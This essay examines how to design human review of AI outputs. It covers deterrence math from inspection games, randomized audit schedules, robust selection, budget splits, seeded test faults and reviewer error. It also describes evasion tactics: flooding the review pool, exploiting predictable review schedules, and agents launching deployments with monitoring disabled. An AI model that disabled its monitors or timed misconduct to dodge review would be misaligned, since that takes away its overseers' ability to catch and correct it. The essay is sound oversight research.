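| 1,999 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |

The second-to-last row matches the average chance that a person at Anthropic reads a flagged transcript. The last row matches the higher estimate of that chance for all transcripts, flagged or not. At one in a million, a penalty deters only if the loss is about a million times the gain. Few penalties are that large, so human review at this rate can't deter much by itself. An automated response, such as suspending an account when a monitor flags it, raises p to the chance of a flag.

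Mistakes by reviewers raise the required rate. If they recognise only 70% of the misconduct they read, a requirement of 10% becomes 14.3%. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make good behaviour less rewarding. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, includes them in the calculation. If good behaviour leads to a false accusation with probability α, at a cost of g, the chance of catching misconduct has to exceed

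(b + α × g) ÷ (b + c).

With b = 1, c = 9, g = 5 and α = 2%, that is 11% instead of 10%.

Avenhaus also applied the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so fare dodging breaks even when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that would be 5%. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them, and that inspectors didn't adjust enough to when and how often people travelled. Similarly, reviewing 5% of outputs on average won't deter anyone who can tell when a review is coming.

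### Why the reviewer should commit in advance

If the reviewer is also free to change course, larger penalties can have a surprising effect. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues describe, an AI "solver" can behave well or badly, and an "auditor" earns a reward for catching bad behaviour but pays for each audit and each false alarm. Neither side has a fixed best choice. If the solver always behaves, audits are a waste, and if nobody audits, misconduct pays. In the balance between them,

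audit rate = gain from misconduct ÷ (reward for good behaviour − reward after detected misconduct),

share of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose the gain from misconduct is 1 and the gap between the solver's two rewards is 10. The audit rate is then 10%. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses a further 2 for a false alarm, the solver behaves well 9 ÷ 12 = 75% of the time. Doubling the gap to 20 halves the audit rate to 5% but leaves good behaviour at 75%, because that share depends only on the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues add that this balance isn't stable in general, so two models in training may never settle there.

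The result changes if the reviewer announces a review rate and sticks to it, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits of benefit claims under such a commitment, and proves that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit then never leaves the auditor worse off. In one example, an honest claim pays 1 and a false one pays 2, with a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes it. If each claim is audited with probability p, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average, so lying and honesty pay the same at p = 25%. The auditor has to audit slightly more often than that, because at exactly 25% applicants lose nothing by lying.

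Das and colleagues also found that adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims gives no advantage over fixing them beforehand. Their proof assumes that no single applicant can change the overall pattern of claims. That may hold for ordinary users of a large AI service, but it's doubtful for agents that all run on the same model, since one round of training can change all their outputs at once.

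Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, modelled an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to use over a series of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. A review team that visibly uses up its 50 weekly reviews by Wednesday therefore loses its deterrent for the rest of the week. It should spread the reviews at random over the whole week, or keep the number remaining secret.

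### Several places to misbehave

When misconduct could happen in several places, the team has to divide its reviews among them. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that decides which accesses to patient records to check, knowing that an employee will learn how likely each access is to be checked and choose the best target. The hospital also sets the punishment, but harsher punishment harms the hospital too, for example because a fearful workplace is less productive.

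Suppose a team can review only one of three targets. An attacker gains 1, 4 or 10 from undetected misconduct, depending on the target, and loses 4 if caught. To keep the attacker's best average gain as low as possible, the team should give the third target a 64% chance of review, the second 36% and the first none. The attacker then gains 1.09 on average from either the second or the third target, and only 1 from the unreviewed first target. Blocki and colleagues prove that the best solution usually has this form, with every other target either as attractive as the one the attacker chooses or left without reviews.

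If the penalty for getting caught were doubled to 8, the same single review would remove the gain at all three targets, because review probabilities of 11%, 33% and 56% would make each one just break even. For AI outputs, a harsher penalty might mean permanent bans, and some harmless users would lose their accounts by mistake.

Real teams have more than one reviewer, and some reviewers may lack the clearance or expertise to read certain outputs. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to multiple auditors, each of whom can check only some of the targets.

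### Does the reviewed party weigh penalties?

These calculations assume that somebody compares gains with losses. A company facing a large fine probably does. A user might, but the loss is small if a banned user can open a new account in ten minutes. If a user loses as much by having to replace an account as they gain from one successful misuse, deterring them requires a 50% chance of review.

Most people who face inspection aren't looking for a chance to cheat. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, points out that the inspected party behaves legally "in the vast majority of cases", and questions whether the usual models suit real conflicts. For such people, the formula b ÷ (b + c) overstates how much review is necessary. Many faults in AI outputs are also accidents, which penalties can't deter. Review can still find these faults, but the formula doesn't apply to them.

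The comparison is weakest for a model. It doesn't pay a fine, and a reviewer's verdict changes its behaviour only if the verdict feeds into training or into some other change to the system. In the training game of Agarwal and colleagues, rewards push the solver towards good behaviour when

audit rate × (reward for good behaviour − reward after detected misconduct) > extra reward from misconduct.

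This resembles the inspection game, but the audit rate that matters is the one during training, when another model can do the auditing. If no verdicts on a deployed model's outputs reach training, getting caught brings no training penalty, so even reviewing every output would create no deterrent.

Penalties can shape a model during training. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write programs while a second model checked the code and an outer program kept adjusting both models' rewards. This produced 52% fewer invented or false solutions than their best comparison method. On a separate test, LiveCodeBench, it produced 32% fewer than a fixed right-or-wrong reward. The second model could examine every program, so the experiment isn't evidence that rare human reviews would have a similar effect.

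### A minimum chance of review

A random minimum is useful even where nobody weighs penalties, because it gives every output in the pool some chance of review, whatever its score or its neighbours. (It also provides the known probabilities needed to estimate failure rates.) If every output has at least a 0.1% chance, independently of the others, the chance that reviewers read at least one of m bad outputs is

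1 − 0.999ᵐ.

If reviewers check a random 0.1% of outputs, the chance that their sample includes at least one bad output is 0.1% when there is only one, 9.5% when there are 100, about 50% when there are 693 and about 95% when there are 3,000. A minimum rate of random review is good at catching recurring faults but nearly useless against a single serious act. It doesn't necessarily remove the incentive for repeated misconduct, since 3,000 small gains may outweigh one penalty.

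The same arithmetic applies to repeated audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency, and three annual audits have a 68.6% chance. The three-year figure assumes that the auditor makes a new random selection each year. If the auditor always checked the same eight controls, a company that knew this could keep the deficiency among the other twelve and never get caught.

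A minimum of 0.1% requires many reviews when the pool is large. It would take 100 reviews a week for Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags, twice what people there read now, and 50,000 reviews for a pool of 50 million transcripts.

An attacker can also flood the pool with extra outputs, and the effect depends on whether the team fixes the number of reviews or the probability of review. If the team always draws 50 outputs at random, doubling the pool halves each output's chance of review. If the team reviews each output with a fixed probability, that chance stays the same but the workload doubles, so the attacker can exhaust the reviewers.

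### Defences and their costs

**Secret randomness.** Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a classifier secret isn't a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot from its decisions. Blocki and colleagues want an audit strategy that works even if everyone knows it. A team can publish its selection probabilities and keep only the random draw secret, making the draw after the outputs are final. If the random numbers are unpredictable, nobody can infer this week's draw from last week's. However, outsiders can't see whether the team really drew at random. To address this, the team can give an auditor a sealed copy of the random seed beforehand and let the auditor repeat the draw later.

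The draw must also stay secret until the review is over. Extra logging or a slowdown may reveal which agent runs were selected.

Counting near-copies as one output removes the advantage that the ten added outputs have over group D. The pool in the example becomes five single items, and four reviews include D 80% of the time instead of never. But the attacker can respond by making the ten outputs different enough to remain separate items, which lowers D's chance to 4 in 14, or 29%. Plain facility location would have included D every time against these scattered outputs, so merging protects against a clump but makes the selection weaker against scattered outputs. Merging also discards the information that one kind of output is thirty times as common as another, and a harmful output can go unreviewed because it was merged with harmless near-copies.

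A team can cap how much any one account or agent run counts towards coverage. If the ten added outputs came from one account and the cap were one point, group D would be back in fourth place. An attacker with ten accounts would get around this cap, so it works only as well as the company's checks on who opens accounts. A cap can also hide a real problem if one large customer produces most of an unusual kind of output.

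The cap should limit how much a source can influence the selection, not how many of its outputs people may review. If each account were limited to two reviews, for example, an attacker could use them up with two harmless outputs that are sure to be selected, knowing that no one would review the rest.

With **robust submodular selection**, a team can choose a set of outputs that does reasonably well on several scores instead of trusting one. These could be the scores of different monitors or coverage under different similarity measures. *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, treats this as a game in which the team chooses a set and an opponent then judges it by its lowest score. The team aims to make that lowest score as high as possible.

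Greedy selection can fail badly at this, even when every score is submodular. Suppose two monitors each rate four outputs, and each monitor's score for a set is the sum of its ratings for the outputs in that set.

| Output | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0 | 1 |
| t₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| t₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With two reviews, the best choice is s₁ and s₂, whose lower score is 1. But the lower score for s₁ alone is 0, so greedy selection starts with t₁. It then adds t₂ and ends with a lower score of 0.2. If the ratings of t₁ and t₂ were smaller, greedy selection would reach an even smaller fraction of the best result. Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method limited to the same number of outputs can guarantee any fraction of the best result.

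Their algorithm, SATURATE, gets a guarantee by allowing a larger set:

1. Guess a level that every score should reach.
2. Cap each score at that level, so that going above it earns nothing, and take the average of the capped scores.
3. Add outputs greedily until the average reaches the level, which means that every score has reached it.
4. If this takes too many outputs, lower the level. Otherwise raise it, and repeat until the range is narrow.

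In the example with a level of 1, s₁ raises the average by 0.5 and t₁ raises it by only 0.1, so the method picks s₁ and then s₂.

When the scores are whole numbers, the result is at least as good as the best set of k outputs, but it may need up to

k × (1 + ln[largest total that one output can earn across all the scores])

outputs. If that total were 20, a team that wanted to match the best possible set of 50 might have to read 200. In their experiments, Krause and colleagues kept to the original number of outputs, without the guarantee, and still got good results. When they chose where to measure rainfall among 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest, SATURATE did far better than greedy selection at limiting the uncertainty at the worst-measured location. Its average uncertainty was also comparable to that of a method that optimised the average. A longer paper, *Robust Submodular Observation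 Selection* (2008), extends the method to items with different costs and to compromises between average and worst-case performance.

The protection covers only the scores on the list. If an attacker can fool every monitor in the same way, taking the lowest score doesn't help. The choice of scores can also make the attack on the pool possible again. Suppose the team gave each group of similar outputs its own coverage score. If an attacker added a fifth group to the 100-output example, four reviews would leave at least one group unread. The lowest score would be 0 for every possible selection, so the method would not favor selections that included the password outputs.

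## Splitting the budget and testing the whole process

A review team will usually want to split its budget among the outputs ranked riskiest, a selection that covers the pool, and a random sample, because each tends to include outputs that the others leave out. The team should also add test cases with known faults, because its results won't show real faults that everyone misses.

### One week with 50 reviews

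The split below is an illustration with invented numbers. The right ones depend on the pool and on what the review is for.

| Share | Reviews | Chosen from |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 20 | Flagged outputs, in order of risk score |
| Coverage | 10 | Outputs that the monitor passed with confidence |
| Random | 15 | The whole pool, flagged or not |
| Seeded test cases | 5 | Planted faults that get as far as a reviewer |

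The risk share should end at the point in the ranking where further reviews would find few faults. Suppose past verdicts show that the top ten outputs contain 4 faults a week on average, the next ten contain 1, and each ten after that contains at most 0.2. Reviewing the top twenty then finds an average of 5 faults a week. Using the other 30 reviews on the next 30 outputs in the ranking would add at most 0.6, so little is lost by using them to learn about the rest of the pool instead.

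The coverage reviews go to outputs that the risk ranking never selects. If these outputs fall into about 40 kinds, grouped by what the agent did, ten reviews a week can cover every kind once in four weeks. With 400 kinds, a full round would take 40 weeks, and the team would need broader groups or a larger share of the reviews.

Fifteen random reviews a week come to 60 in four weeks. If 1% of outputs are faulty, the chance of finding three or more faulty outputs among those 60 is only about 2%. If the rate rises to 10%, the chance is 95%. A team that investigates whenever it finds three in four weeks would therefore usually notice a tenfold rise within about a month and would seldom investigate a false alarm. Random reviews at this pace can't confirm that the fault rate is very low. Even if a year of them found no faults, the team could rule out only rates above about 0.4%.

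Sometimes the random draw picks an output that the risk ranking has already chosen. Reviewers need to read it only once, but it has to count in both shares. Drawing a replacement would keep the riskiest outputs out of the random sample and make the estimated failure rate too low.

Five seeded cases a week make 65 in a quarter. If reviewers catch 80% of them, the quarterly catch rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A single week's rate means very little, because reviewers who catch 80% of cases on average will still miss at least two out of five in 26% of weeks.

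Reviewers should see all 50 outputs in random order, with nothing to show which share each came from. If they know the source, they will expect faults in the outputs that topped the risk ranking and none in those drawn at random.

Some results would justify moving reviews:

| Result | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Places 11 to 20 in the risk ranking yield no faults for eight weeks | Move five reviews from risk to coverage |
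| Random reviews find three or more faults in four weeks | Move five from risk to random until the new rate is clear, and search the pool for similar outputs |
| A coverage review finds a serious fault that the monitor passed | Move five from risk to outputs of that kind for a month |
| After six months, coverage has found no more faults per review than random | Move the coverage reviews to the random share, which also gives an estimate |
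| Reviewers catch fewer than 60% of the seeded cases in a quarter | Read fewer outputs, more slowly |

If places 11 to 20 still held one fault a week on average, eight weeks without one would happen by chance about once in 5,000 times, so the first change is fairly safe. The third change is based on a single fault, so it lasts only a month. Whatever the results, the random share shouldn't fall to zero, because it gives every output in the pool some chance of review.

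### Measuring the process from end to end

A faulty output has to get through every stage of the process before anyone acts on it, so the overall catch rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Share left of all faults |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the output | 90% | 90% |
| Monitor flags it | 90% | 81% |
| Filter keeps it | 85% | 69% |
| Selection sends it to a person | 80% | 55% |
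| Reviewer recognises the fault | 80% | 44% |

No stage in this invented example loses more than a fifth of what reaches it, yet the process misses 56 faults in every 100.

The first row is easy to forget. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring". A test that feeds faulty transcripts directly to the monitor can't detect disabled monitoring.

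Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results can also mislead. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and half are subtle, and each of four stages catches all the obvious faults that reach it but only 60% of the subtle ones. Tested on fresh cases, each stage catches 80% of faults, and multiplying the four rates gives 41%. The whole process actually catches 56%, because the faults that the early stages catch and pass on are mostly obvious, and later stages catch those too. But it catches only 13% of the subtle faults, which neither total shows. The team should follow the same seeded cases through the whole process and report the results by difficulty.

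Planted cases that the monitor or filter drops take up no review time. In the five-stage example, the team would need to plant about nine cases a week for five to reach a reviewer. After three months it would have followed 117 cases, enough to measure the 44% to within about 9 percentage points.

Regular test cases would also show when a stage has stopped working altogether. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure. If a filter normally stops 90% of planted test requests, the chance that it misses five in a row is 1 in 100,000, so planting five a day would expose a disabled filter within about a day.

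### What companies publish

In its 2026 assessment, GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies make public. Anthropic's figures on planted attacks cover the process only up to the monitor's flag (the second row of the table). OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged, which shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

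A reader raised the same objection in the online discussion of OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* (2026), calling employee reports "a pretty low bar". The post's author replied that a model would first have to devise an attack on the monitor, and that the written reasoning of current models would probably reveal this. The author added that training models to hide their reasoning, and attacking the monitor in other ways, was now a high priority. The reply gives a reason to expect the monitor to work, but not the missing catch rate.

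GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of planted attacks the monitoring process sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make sure that the planted attacks resemble real ones.

An outsider could fill in most of the five-stage table with the first three numbers. Each fraction would need a date, since companies change what they monitor.

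Pistillo and colleagues propose a single measure for the whole process, the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. In the five-stage example, it would be 56%. Other fields already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and US clinical laboratories must process samples without knowing the results the regulator expects.

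The human stage is the least tested part of AI review. Apollo Research has planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

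Their second proposal concerns decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model. The company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and measure how often people override them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. An override rate has a similar weakness, because someone who rejects every proposal would score 100%. The test should therefore include sound proposals too, and tests of reviewers should include harmless outputs.

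Detection time should also be broken into stages. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In the OpenAI incident with the 15-minute flag, the last stage took nearly 90% of the time.

### Do the test cases resemble real failures?

A catch rate for planted faults applies to real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Suppose a process catches 90% of blatant faults and 20% of subtle ones. If every planted fault is blatant but nine in ten real faults are subtle, the team will report a catch rate of 90% when the true rate is 27%.

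Nobody can fully answer this objection, because the worst failures may be of a kind no one has seen. Pistillo and colleagues also expect tests to overstate detection, since both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

A team can still avoid the most obvious mistakes by starting from a real transcript and changing only the steps that contain the fault, so that length, style and file names stay natural. It can then check whether a person or a simple classifier can tell planted cases from real ones by anything other than the fault.

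Faults that reviewers once missed make especially good test cases. The hospital study described below included some mammograms that a radiologist had called normal even though cancer was visible in them. Doctors found the cancer one or two years later. An AI company could similarly use old transcripts that a reviewer cleared before the damage came to light. Even these faults are easier to catch than the hardest real ones, since someone eventually discovered them.

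### The reviewer as the last stage

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

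Difficult images alone can't explain the gap, because all six radiologists found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. However, they knew the second session was an experiment, so something other than the number of cancers may have contributed to the gap. False alarms were more common in that session (27% against 20%), though the difference could be chance.

A gap of that size would matter in the five-stage example. If reviewers caught 88% of faults, the whole process would catch 48%, but if they caught 70%, it would catch 39%. A company that tests its reviewers on a batch of half-faulty transcripts could easily report the higher figures when the lower ones are true.

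Most laboratory studies of visual search find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives one explanation, which is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. All of these studies used images, and their results may not apply to reading long transcripts.

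If reviewers become careless because faults are rare, planting more faults might help. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this with volunteers who searched for a target in noisy images. In one condition, two people read every image, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

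The volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe saw no convincing improvement in telling the two apart. They advised against a clinical trial. For a team with 50 reviews a week, a 44% share would mean 22 test cases, so the team should use five to measure its reviewers and shouldn't expect them to make anyone more attentive.

A second reader may also help less than expected. Two people who each catch 80% of faults would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

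Tiredness is harder to quantify. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* lists depleted mental resources among the proposed causes of search errors but doesn't give the size of the effect. A team can spread its seeded cases over the day and compare early catch rates with late ones. With 65 cases a quarter, only a difference of about 20 percentage points would be detectable, so the comparison would take a year or more unless tiredness has a very large effect.

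### Relying on the AI's judgement

Reviewers often see what an AI concluded before they form their own view. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how well 1,339 Greek teachers corrected a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a student's work with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The correct score was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had, then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the correct one.

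| Error in the score | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh score less when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics raises it to 0.30 points, or 22%, which is the figure Goulas and colleagues report. The AI label made no significant difference to how much teachers corrected the lenient score.

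In a review queue, a false alarm is like the harsh score, and a faulty output that the monitor passed is like the lenient one. By this analogy, the AI label made people worse at clearing false alarms but no worse at catching missed faults. Under both labels, teachers ended up well over a point from the right grade on average, even though the list in front of them revealed it. That result is more troubling for oversight, because a reviewer with a 200-step transcript has no such list.

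General distrust of AI didn't protect them. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers had rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague. Explicit warnings may help a little more, at least with noticing some errors, which is easier than correcting them all. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people who had been warned said they noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't.

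Reviewers can also adopt an AI's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Those helped by a biased AI made more errors than those working alone, and they made them on the type of image that the AI got wrong. If the same happens in a review queue, human review will be weakest on the faults it is most needed to catch.

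Summaries add another risk because they can leave out the fault. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also says that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Clinicians who check a note were at least present at the appointment, whereas a reviewer who reads only the summary of a transcript has no other knowledge of what the agent did.

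Reviewers should therefore read the key steps of the transcript and record a first verdict before they see the AI's. The team can also plant faults that the summary doesn't mention. If reviewers catch far fewer of these than faults it does mention, they are judging the summary instead of the output.

### What to record

Someone who wasn't there should be able to reconstruct why reviewers read these 50 outputs and no others. That requires records from every stage:

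| Record | What it allows others to check |
|---|---|
| Which outputs were in the pool, and which kinds were left out | Whether the results apply to everything the AI did |
| Versions and settings of the monitor, filter and similarity measure | Whether a change in the results came from the AI or from the process |
| Scores for every output, including unread ones | Whether the ranking was followed |
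| Each output's inclusion probability, and the random seed | Whether the draw was fair and the failure rate is correct |
| The share or shares that selected each output | What each share finds per review |
| First and final verdicts, reading time, and what the AI had shown the reviewer | How far reviewers rely on the AI |
| Times of the action, flag, review and remedy | Where delays occur |
| A sealed list of seeded cases, opened after review | The catch rate, and that no planted fault entered the failure rate |
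| Every change to the split, with the reason | Whether the team moved reviews away from awkward findings |

The scores must date from the time of selection. If the team rescores old outputs with a newer monitor, a fault that the old monitor missed may appear to have always ranked near the top. Agents under review must not be able to edit the records or read the list of seeded cases.

Outsiders can't check a company's claims without the records. Anthropic told members of the US Congress that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in three cybersecurity incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar published a reply objecting that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

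Companies have reasons to withhold some details. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring only in its unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. Transcripts may also contain customers' private information. A company could publish the catch rates, the budget split and the definition of the pool, and give the rest to an outside auditor. The auditor could then rerun the selection for a randomly chosen past week and ask the company to explain any difference between the auditor's list of outputs and its own.
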